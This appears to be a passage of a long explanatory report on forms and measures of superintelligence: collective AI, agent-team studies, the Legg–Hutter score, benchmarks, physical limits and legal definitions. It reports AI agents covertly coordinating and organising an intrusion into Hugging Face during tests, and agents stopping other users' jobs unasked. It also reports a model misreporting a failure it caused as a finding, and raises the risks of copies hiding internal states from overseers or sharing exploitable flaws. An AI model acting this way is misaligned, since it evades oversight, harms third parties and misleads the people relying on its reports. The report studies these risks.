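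Developers can achieve only so much by removing documents from the training data. A model cannot repeat instructions it has never seen, so filtering works best against recall. It works less well against a system that can rebuild the instructions from permitted sources, look them up with a search tool or read them in a document that a user supplies. Developers could also remove the harmless facts from which a system could rebuild the instructions, but doctors and vaccine researchers need many of them. The better a system is at combining facts, the more developers have to remove for the same protection, and filtering cannot remove what the system discovers for itself.

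Drexler argues for restricting the information and resources that go into and out of a system, and for narrowing its task without necessarily narrowing its knowledge. A translation system, for example, translates better if it knows a lot about the world. Limiting it to translation stops it from planning an attack, though somebody could still ask it to translate a dangerous paper.

Restricted access keeps the knowledge in the system and limits who can use it. A company might offer a full version to vetted laboratories, keep records of what they ask, and give everyone else a version that refuses certain requests. Researchers keep the benefits, but a vetted user may still misuse the system, and an outsider may split a dangerous question into innocent ones and spread them over several accounts. To catch this, monitors would have to connect questions from different accounts. Restricted access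 also depends on keeping the weights secret, because anyone who obtains them can make perfect copies that the company cannot take back.

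## Collective superintelligence: many systems working together

Copies of an AI can share everything they know without working together. A thousand copies might all have read the 1974 veterinary journal, yet spend the night simulating the same ten molecules. A group can do better than its members only if it divides the work, combines the results and settles disagreements. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with access to every earlier physics text. He had time to use the knowledge in those texts because other people produced his food.

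Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, as given in EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, requires a group to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. No existing organisation can qualify, because each is itself a current cognitive system and cannot vastly outperform itself. The word "current" also means that the standard depends on the date, so the science of 2026 might well qualify by the standard of 1700.

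### Firms, science and states

Groups already do intellectual work that no member could do alone. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gives the examples of ten therapists, who can see ten times as many patients as one, and a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its staff. But neither group needs a thought that none of its members could have.

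In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, the economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research said that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already superintelligent, and that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese system of factory management. Workers who received selected information about the whole production process became better at improving their own step. Managers couldn't teach every worker everything about building a car, so they had to bet on which information mattered most.

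Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that corporations are superhuman only at tasks that many people can work on in parallel. At other tasks, their performance ranges from below human level to that of a very able person. For example, a car company can design an engine, a gearbox and a braking system at the same time, but it hires one good speechwriter to write a good speech. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* also calls corporations superintelligent only in a limited sense.

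Organisations are also slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the American retailer Target. An employee can react immediately, but no faster than anyone else would. The company's own intelligence went into its procedures for handling theft, which may have taken months or years to work out. Similarly, a state can run a pension system for a century, which no person could do, but it can also take years to make a decision that one competent official could make in an afternoon.

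Science has the best claim to being a collective superintelligence, since it covers nearly every subject and builds on its own results. But its output does not grow in proportion to its size. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that improving computer chips at the usual rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one reader blames poor organisation, because researchers in a field can read and absorb only so many papers. Another, who had worked on graphene, answers that the early experiments were simple and that each new publishable one was far harder than the last. If the second reader is right, a superintelligent group would face the same rising difficulty.

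Weyl and his critics disagree partly about what "superintelligence" means. He cares more about whether a system monitors itself and responds to new information, as a state does, than about whether it completes tasks as a person would. Firms and states don't meet the task-based definitions that most AI researchers use. Weyl also argues that AI systems cut off from people lose the feedback that keeps them stable, and become dangerous and less useful. He could be right about that even if no corporation is superintelligent.

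### When numbers help

Voting is the simplest way to combine many judgements. Suppose that n people (an odd number) vote between two answers, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. The effect also works in reverse: if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is right only 2 per cent of the time.

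This depends heavily on the voters judging independently. If all 101 voters make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single voter. If they judge independently on half the questions, and on the other half all repeat a newspaper that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time overall. No number of extra voters could raise that above 80 per cent.

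Copies of one AI model are far from independent. A vote among them can correct random errors, since each copy may err in a different place, but not a misconception they all learned in training. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how alike copies can be. In one test, 16 AI agents with one job each chose between two simulated servers, one with room for six jobs a round and the other for two. The agents could see how many requests each server had received. All 16 chose the larger server, the ten it turned away all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all switched back. This happened in all 12 groups.

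In another test, nine agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 learned that the larger of two servers had recovered from a failure. All nine chose it, so it completed six jobs while the other server sat idle. Together, the servers could have completed eight. Each agent was pursuing its own job, and any one of them would have done better by choosing the empty server. With two other models, Ezaki and colleagues got better results by giving each agent a different number without saying what it was for, which was enough to make the copies choose differently.

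A group can also ask everyone for an idea and keep the best one. If the quality of ideas follows a normal curve, the best of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each extra standard deviation therefore requires far more people than the last. The method also assumes somebody in the group can recognise the best idea.

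Larger groups have more communicating to do as well. If every member may need to talk to every other, n members have

n(n − 1)/2

possible links, which is 28 for a group of eight, 120 for 16 and about 450 million for 30,000. A hierarchy needs far fewer, since 30,000 people who each report to one manager have only 29,999 links. But a message between departments then passes through several managers, and each may leave something out.

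### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part. Four strong young players advised them, and they had a day to discuss each move before voting on it. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves.

The World played far better than its average member could have, and Kasparov said that he had never put so much effort into a game. But the group still lost to one person, despite having enormous numbers, plenty of time and chess computers. Voting works badly in the positions that matter most, because a tempting wrong move attracts most voters at once. A member who finds the right move then has to persuade thousands of weaker players. Errors also become likely over a long game, since even a majority that is right 98 per cent of the time has only a 29 per cent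 chance of getting through 62 moves without a mistake.

It was only one game, and Kasparov later acknowledged reading the World's public discussions during it. Still, a single copy of any modern chess engine would beat both sides. Adding weaker minds is a poor substitute for one very good mind when the task requires holding the whole position in view.

### Teams of AI agents

Experiments with AI agents show a similar split between kinds of work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

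Teams did best at financial analysis, where different agents could search different sources at the same time. A team directed by a coordinator succeeded 63 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for a single agent, a relative improvement of 80.8 per cent. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than the single agent. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting the wall. In the team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked supplies that everyone could already see, and a third did the only necessary work.

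On the other tasks, the best teams gained a little or nothing, and all the teams did slightly worse at repairing software. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. The budget explains part of this, because messages between agents used tokens that the agents could have used for thinking. The loss might be smaller if a company paid for more computing.

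Kim and colleagues report that agents working without any checks on one another amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, but the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

The models in that study date from 2025, but newer teams also have limits. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later. In its tests of teams building applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. Teams of eight don't necessarily produce the best software, however.

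### Competent or cooperative

Better models might not have this limit, depending on what they get better at. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate competence, meaning skill at tasks, from coordination, meaning how well agents work with others. In their main example, a firm of m workers produces this much per worker:

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

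L is the firm's competence and c its average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. The last one weighs what workers gain by building on one another's work against the attention they lose by keeping in touch. If c is below 1, output per worker peaks at a best size of

m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1.

A firm with c = 0.75 does best with six workers, and a firm with c = 0.97 does best with about 57. Greater competence makes every worker more productive but leaves the best size unchanged. If c is above 1, there is no best size, because output per worker keeps rising as the firm grows.

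The example also shows why copies of one AI may be less competent than a mixed team. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the opposite scores. Because a firm needs both skills, either worker alone has a competence of only 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of each has 5. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. An AI that scored 3 at both skills would be more competent than either worker alone but less competent than the team, and adding copies would leave its competence at 3. Adding a human coordinator who scores only 1 at both skills but has c = 0.97 raises the output of a six-person team from about 83 to 91.

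Imas and colleagues call an AI *supercompetent* if it outperforms every human at every task but its coordination is 1 or less. In the example, the best firm of such AIs has only about seven copies. A *supercooperative* AI has coordination above 1 but does not outperform the best human at every task. To count as ASI under their definition, an AI must outperform every human at every task, have coordination above 1, and coordinate better than every human.

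Under Imas and colleagues' formula, crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. When a firm grows from a thousand copies to a million, its output per copy rises by about 32 per cent if c = 1.04. It falls by about 24 per cent if c = 0.96. But above the threshold the largest firm is always the most productive, so one giant AI firm could take over any market big enough to buy its output. Imas and colleagues call the formula a little ad hoc and do not present the results as forecasts.

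AI systems could plausibly become a collective superintelligence because copies can pass on their complete working state and pursue the same objective, which human colleagues cannot. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a hypothetical Google in which copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replace all 30,000 middle managers, check every code change and answer every customer. The copies would still have to keep track of one another's decisions, and they would tend to overlook the same things.

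Imas and colleagues judge that current AI is fairly poor at coordination. They cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. OpenAI researchers have found that agents in training easily settle into working separately instead of dividing up the work.

### From many AGIs to an ASI

Genewein and colleagues describe groups of AGI agents as one of four routes from AGI to ASI. The agents would specialise, delegate work to one another and form what philosophers call group agents, such as a fully automated corporation with aims of its own. Developers could design such a group deliberately, or it could grow out of a market in which agents buy and sell services. In that market, prices and auctions would direct the work without anyone understanding the whole system.

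Centralised organisation might work better for AIs than for people. A human chief executive can talk to only a few employees a day, so large companies need many layers of managers. An AI executive could in effect talk to everyone, so the company would need fewer layers and would lose less information between them.

This route would matter most if individual AIs stopped improving at about the human level, perhaps because they had learned to think only in human concepts. More chips could still provide more agents, and specialisation could free up resources for further agents and more specialisation. But Genewein and colleagues say that specialists in today's AI teams are often the same general model with different instructions, and that the teams gain mostly by working in parallel. They consider it an open question how much more a group of similar models can achieve. To count as an ASI by their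 standard, the group would have to outperform a large collective of experts, which is also specialised and well coordinated.

### Well-behaved agents in a careless team

Safety tests usually examine one agent working for one user. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude models that behave well alone also do so in a team. In one task, the models had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, and warned that a missed case is fatal.

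Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500, so the budget for the 100 test patients covered only 14 treatments. Since 28 of the patients had sepsis, any program that kept to the budget would miss at least half the cases.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers, who were each responsible for one part of the program. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with a team than with a single agent. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the two weakest. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent, at 3 points. A team's good behaviour on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

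Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people to do less about an emergency when others are present. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it if they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but for much less on the news task. An agent that sticks to its assigned part is following instructions, as its developers trained it to do, but if all eight agents do this, none of them checks the finished work.

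Some obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review one another's code and telling every agent it was personally responsible for safety. It worked better to put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements. The safety lead got the team to test and fix the program, while the written requirements seem to have made agents more cautious in their own parts. The study covers only Claude models and measures success by how closely a team matches a single agent, and that agent may itself strike a poor balance.

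### Agents that serve different people

The programmers shared a goal, but agents working for different users may not. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. In all four simulated settings, these teams did worse than a single coordinator that served every user.

In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 64 per cent for the coordinator. Without messages, they achieved 7 per cent. Many agents in larger teams never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking.

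In another setting, patients' agents had to book urgent appointments at a full clinic. When the facts arrived in several calls, the Opus 5 agent in charge still had everything it needed for 57 per cent of the patients the agents failed to book. The agents often chose a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Together, stricter booking instructions and an order to act on information from other callers raised the teams' success from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

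Paliskara and colleagues found no remedy that worked in every setting. A team lead helped with the computing budget, while agents sharing a queue for software changes needed to know which changes mattered most. A single coordinator for everyone is often the simplest solution, but people with conflicting interests may not agree on who should control it.

### One flaw in every copy

Agents can also coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe cybersecurity tests in July 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a shared software store and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, came to share false beliefs about the system that graded them, and organised a 700-agent intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A test of one isolated agent could not have revealed this coordination.

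Better coordination might also lead copies to pass their internal states directly to one another, which would leave overseers without a readable record, as latent reasoning does.

Copies of one model are also more likely to fail together. Suppose three reviewers each miss a dangerous error 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand cases. If they are copies with the same blind spot, they all miss it once in ten, and a hundred more copies would not help. An attacker who finds an input that makes one copy misbehave can use it against every copy, including the ones meant to monitor the others.

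The same uniformity makes repairs easier, because a developer who fixes the flaw in one copy can fix it in all of them. The danger is greatest before anyone knows about the flaw. Developers can reduce it by releasing a new model to a small part of the group first, and by using a different company's model as the reviewer. That reviewer may still share some of the flaws, since most large models learn from much of the same text.

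## Whether the dimensions fit on one scale

A very fast mind, a very good mind and a thousand copies of an ordinary mind could each outperform a team of experts. Ranking them requires deciding how much each kind of advantage counts. The most ambitious attempt to put them on one scale is a measure that gives every possible agent a single number. Genewein and colleagues use it as a rough guide.

### The Legg–Hutter score

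Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and the cycle repeats. Any game, puzzle or job can be an environment if a computer program could describe how it behaves and its total reward never exceeds 1. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ.

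Here π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Suppose there were only three environments, with programs of one, two and three bits, so that their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The first rewards the agent for always pressing the same button, and the second for alternating between two buttons. The third is a playground slide, where the agent has to give up a small reward at the bottom and climb before it can collect a larger one on the way down. Agent A earns 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in the three environments, and agent B earns 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. Their scores are

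A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.5875

B: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.6125.

B comes out slightly more intelligent, although A is much better at the simplest task.

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. An agent that usually assumes the simple rule will do well on this measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force outside puzzles, since the simplest explanation of a patient's symptoms is often wrong, and a doctor who always acted on it would do harm.

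AIXI, an agent Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about its environment and gives the simpler ones more weight. It drops or downgrades hypotheses as observations come in, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future. Another agent may score higher in a particular environment, but none can have a higher weighted average across environments.

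Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. To find the shortest program for an environment, we would have to try all the shorter ones. Some of those would run forever, and there is no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter suggest estimating the score by testing agents on a large random sample of environments, and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force approximations of AIXI exist, but that steady gains in intelligence require very rapidly growing amounts of computing.

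### What the score counts and what it misses

The environment waits for the agent's answer, so an agent that takes a century over each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. Legg and Hutter left resources out of the measure on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. Speed affects the score only if the environment keeps running while the agent thinks. For example, a slow agent would crash in a flight simulator that advances every tenth of a second and treats a missing answer as "do nothing".

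Knowledge of our world adds little to the score either. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, chess would have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹. Legg and Hutter accept that Deep Blue would therefore score very low, below a simple program that only keeps statistics on which action has led to reward after each observation. A program describing hospitals and bacteria would be far longer than one for chess, so having read every medical journal would add almost nothing to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

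Groups fare better under the score because it does not depend on what happens inside the agent. A million copies that answer through one channel therefore count as a single agent.

Which of two agents ranks higher can also depend on the reference machine, the computer or programming language used to measure program length. Suppose that in another language the program for alternating buttons is one bit longer, which lowers its weight from 0.25 to 0.125. A now scores 0.525 and B 0.5125, so A ranks higher, although neither agent has changed. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the reference machine is simple, but admit that they have no elegant solution.

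### Ten abilities and ten axes

Practical tests start from a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list from a well-established theory of human cognition. Each of its ten abilities counts for 10 per cent of the total score, and they include reasoning, mathematics, general knowledge, working memory, long-term memory storage and processing speed. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with good scores in knowledge and a severe weakness in long-term memory storage.

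An average hides such a weakness. A system that could not store any new memories would lose only ten points, though it could hardly keep a job. In a comment on an article about AI at work, a reader reports that GPT-5's score falls from 57 to roughly 24 per cent under a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles. The test also measures ability only up to the level of a well-educated adult, so a system that thinks a million times faster than people gets the same ten points for speed as one that only matches them.

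*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines scores in a way that penalises a weakness on any one axis. Its name refers to the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they could use. The scale has ten axes, such as planning, memory, coordination, autonomy and economic throughput, each scored from 0 to 1. It combines them with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so a low score lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. A system with nine axes at 0.9 and one at 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.82 but, with equal weights, a geometric mean of only 0.72. A system at 0.75 on every axis gets 0.75 by either method, so it ranks below the first system on the ordinary average and above it on the geometric mean.

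The top of an axis can be the performance of an expert team. Chojecki estimates the uncertainty of each result by repeatedly resampling the tasks, which would help show whether a system's lead over such a team was more than luck. But the scale caps every score at 1, so a system that barely matched the experts on everything would get the same index as one that was a thousand times better. The difference would be visible only in the raw results.

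The table shows roughly where each dimension of superintelligence would appear in the three measures.

| Dimension | Legg–Hutter score | *A Definition of AGI* | Chojecki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Only if the environment does not wait | One ability in ten | Partly, in economic throughput |
| Depth | In environments that reward long plans | Partly, in reasoning and working memory | The planning axis |
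| Quality | In the rewards earned | Mainly in reasoning | In the quality of task results |
| Collective knowledge | Hardly at all | General knowledge and long-term memory | Partly, in the memory axis |
| Working in groups | A group counts as one agent | Not at all | The coordination axis |

An overseer needs to know whether she will be short of time, unable to follow the reasoning or missing a fact from another field. Even a perfect score on one of these measures would not give her this information, because two systems with the same total could cause different problems.

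### Kelly's objection

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence is not one dimension, so it makes no sense to call a machine "smarter than humans". Different minds are good at different things. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but that ability alone is not enough to rank squirrels above or below us.

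One reply is that abilities tend to go together, but this correlation was found in people and does not have to hold for AI. Legg and Hutter note that standard intelligence tests all measure approximately the same thing in people. They also point out that a computer could get a respectable IQ score with a collection of special programs for number series, shapes and analogies, and be nearly useless at anything else. The uneven abilities of AI systems in 2026 suggest that the correlation holds only loosely for them.

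A better reply, which doesn't depend on the correlation, is that an AI ahead of people on every ability is also ahead on any weighted average of those abilities, so nobody has to agree on a single scale first. Most definitions require a lead only on *virtually* all tasks, so an extreme choice of weights could still put people ahead. If an AI led by 50 points on nine abilities and trailed by 10 on the tenth, people would come out ahead only if the tenth had more than five-sixths of the total weight.

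Kelly is right about systems that lead on some abilities and trail badly on others, as all current AI systems do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost an AGI for work on a computer. He finds it often at the level of a human expert, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. Kelly's argument could also apply to two superintelligences that were both far ahead of us. If one were faster and the other a better thinker, there might be no fact about which was more intelligent.

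### Two models with the same score

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even when that number is accurate, it can hide a model's strengths and weaknesses. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable led in software engineering by 167 to 164. The overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to write software. Small leads are also unstable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, equal to Astra's in Lee's report.

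Epoch also tests models on its own work and grades the results by hand, as it would an employee's. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65 per cent of the requirements. A human employee would have had to revise or redo any of these results.

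The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was shown many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

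The November round compared the successors of these two models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that they roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 82 per cent on Epoch's own tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 per cent. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why AI performs differently on benchmarks and real work. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare them with people. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. But the hand-graded test is skewed too. It covers the work of one research organisation, and Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. If Epoch removes every task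 that AI masters, "no task passed" will remain true until very late in AI's development.

Choosing different work reverses the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks, although they found it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best AI to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology, and deliberately left out government and real estate. This selection is reasonable, but it is a choice of weights, just as 2^(−K) is.

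Like the Legg–Hutter score, such rankings can also leave out time. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Fable 5.2 led another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. That speed would be fine for checking a proof overnight but useless for answering an emergency call, where a model with a slightly lower score that answered in ten seconds would be more capable.

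### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom avoids the need for a single ranking by distinguishing what each form of superintelligence can do itself (its direct reach) from what it can do by first building other systems (its indirect reach). In direct reach, a speed superintelligence is best at long series of steps that must happen quickly, a collective one at work that divides into parts, and a quality one at problems the other two could not solve in practice. He considers their indirect reach equal because each could eventually build the others.

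Even if a fast mind could eventually design a better kind of mind, doing so might take years. Suppose the design takes 5,000 years of human-quality thinking. A mind 10,000 times faster than ours would finish the thinking in six months. But if the design also requires twenty training runs of three months each, and each depends on the results of the last, the project takes at least five years. Amdahl's law applies here too, since faster thinking doesn't shorten the runs. And if the design depends on an idea that no human-quality mind would ever have, the project never succeeds. Deutsch would deny that such ideas exist, so whether indirect reach is equal depends partly on whether he is right.

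Some of these conversions are much easier than others. To become a group, a fast mind mainly needs more chips to run copies of itself, though the copies still have to coordinate. A group can work on becoming faster by developing better chips, a familiar engineering problem that its members can split among themselves. Nobody knows how to turn either into a better thinker.

Each conversion also costs money, but the cost may fall quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four a year, through better hardware and more efficient algorithms. If that rate continues, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten, so a high price would be more likely to delay a conversion than prevent it. However, the estimate covers only work that today's AI can do, and a new form of intelligence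 might need far more computing than anything yet built.

Diminishing returns could matter more than either time or money. Suppose each improvement in an AI's design requires twice as much research as the one before, and the first takes a year. If each improvement makes the AI 1.5 times as productive at research, the second takes 16 months, the third 21, and the first ten take about 50 years. If each makes it three times as productive, the second takes eight months, and all ten take less than three years. Genewein and colleagues stress that the difference between two such rates is hard to measure at the start, when it would be most useful to know.

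Chojecki proves that, under certain conditions, an agent at level 3 of the scale, below full AGI, will eventually reach level 5, which is superintelligence. The main condition is that it improves itself fast enough. The theorem makes Bostrom's claim more precise but doesn't settle it, because the dispute is about whether real systems would keep improving that fast. Chojecki proposes measuring the rate of improvement as the growth in capability per unit of resources that the agent decides to use. A steady fall in that ratio would indicate diminishing returns.

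Without a time limit, indirect reach does not even distinguish a superintelligence from people, because if humans can build one, everything it can do is within our own indirect reach. The idea is more useful as a warning to overseers. Safeguards have to suit a system's direct reach today, but a safeguard that works only because the system is slow, or because there is only one copy, may stop working once the system can design chips or rent computers.

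### Limits on every form

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply to every form of superintelligence. Some come from physics. No signal travels faster than light, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and there are limits to how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how much information a given space can hold. Most of these physical limits leave enormous room to improve on present computers.

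The speed of light would be noticeable much sooner, because the faster minds think, the harder it is for large numbers of them to work together. A message to the other side of the Earth and back takes at least 0.13 seconds, which would feel like a day and a half to minds that think a million times faster than people. A group of such minds would have to either spread around the world and work as colleagues once did by post, or crowd into one place and compete for power and cooling.

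Physical processes also take time, however fast an AI thinks. An AI can replace an experiment with a simulation only if the simulation is precise enough, which is difficult for the weather, living things, economies and societies. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter that we can describe may be physically impossible. These limits hold back a fast mind most, because it would spend the largest share of its time waiting.

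A lack of information can also limit any mind. If a small error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, forecasting ten days further ahead requires measurements 32 times as precise, however clever the forecaster is. The theory of AIXI gives a related limit on learning. No system can make fewer prediction mistakes than AIXI's method when the mistakes are averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. A real superintelligence would need more data than AIXI's method, though perhaps far less than people need.

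Other limits come from the theory of computation. A puzzle with 300 on-off switches has about 10⁹⁰ settings, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no AI could try them all, however fast it ran or however many copies it had. A better thinker might find a method that avoids most of the search. Complexity theory describes problems for which no quick method seems to exist, but many of its limits are unproved. Genewein and colleagues also note that these limits often concern the worst cases, and that in practice approximate answers can be good and take little computation.

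Mathematicians have proved that no system can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, and that any consistent set of rules for proof that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. A superintelligence could not escape either limit by thinking faster, for longer or in larger groups, but it could still settle many of the particular cases that people care about.

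Genewein and colleagues admit that it is not easy to determine from the limits they list whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. A cure for ageing would break no known law of physics or logic, but it might still take decades of trials, because waiting may be the only way to find out whether a treatment adds thirty years to people's lives.

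## How laws, governments and companies use the word

A vague definition of superintelligence can do more harm in a law than in a philosophy book. If a law bans superintelligence, a court may have to decide whether a particular system qualifies, and its decision could depend on how it interprets a word such as "significantly". Money can also depend on a definition. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights would end at that point.

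### One name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes a passage under which the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order's stated reason is that today's systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence".

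The order borrows its definition from an existing statute on AI. The statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter does that. The definition uses none of the dimensions of superintelligence and doesn't compare the system with people at all. It might even exclude a real superintelligence, since the objectives have to be "human-defined" and a machine could choose its own. (A lawyer could answer that its developers gave it objectives in training.)

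So far the executive order has mostly changed the vocabulary. The law firm Wiley explains in an alert, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are and that federal law still covers the same technologies. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects companies to have trouble keeping track of two sets of terms, which will sometimes mean the same systems and sometimes not. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a new federal definition. That draft could matter much more than the renaming, because Congress could use it to change which systems existing laws cover.

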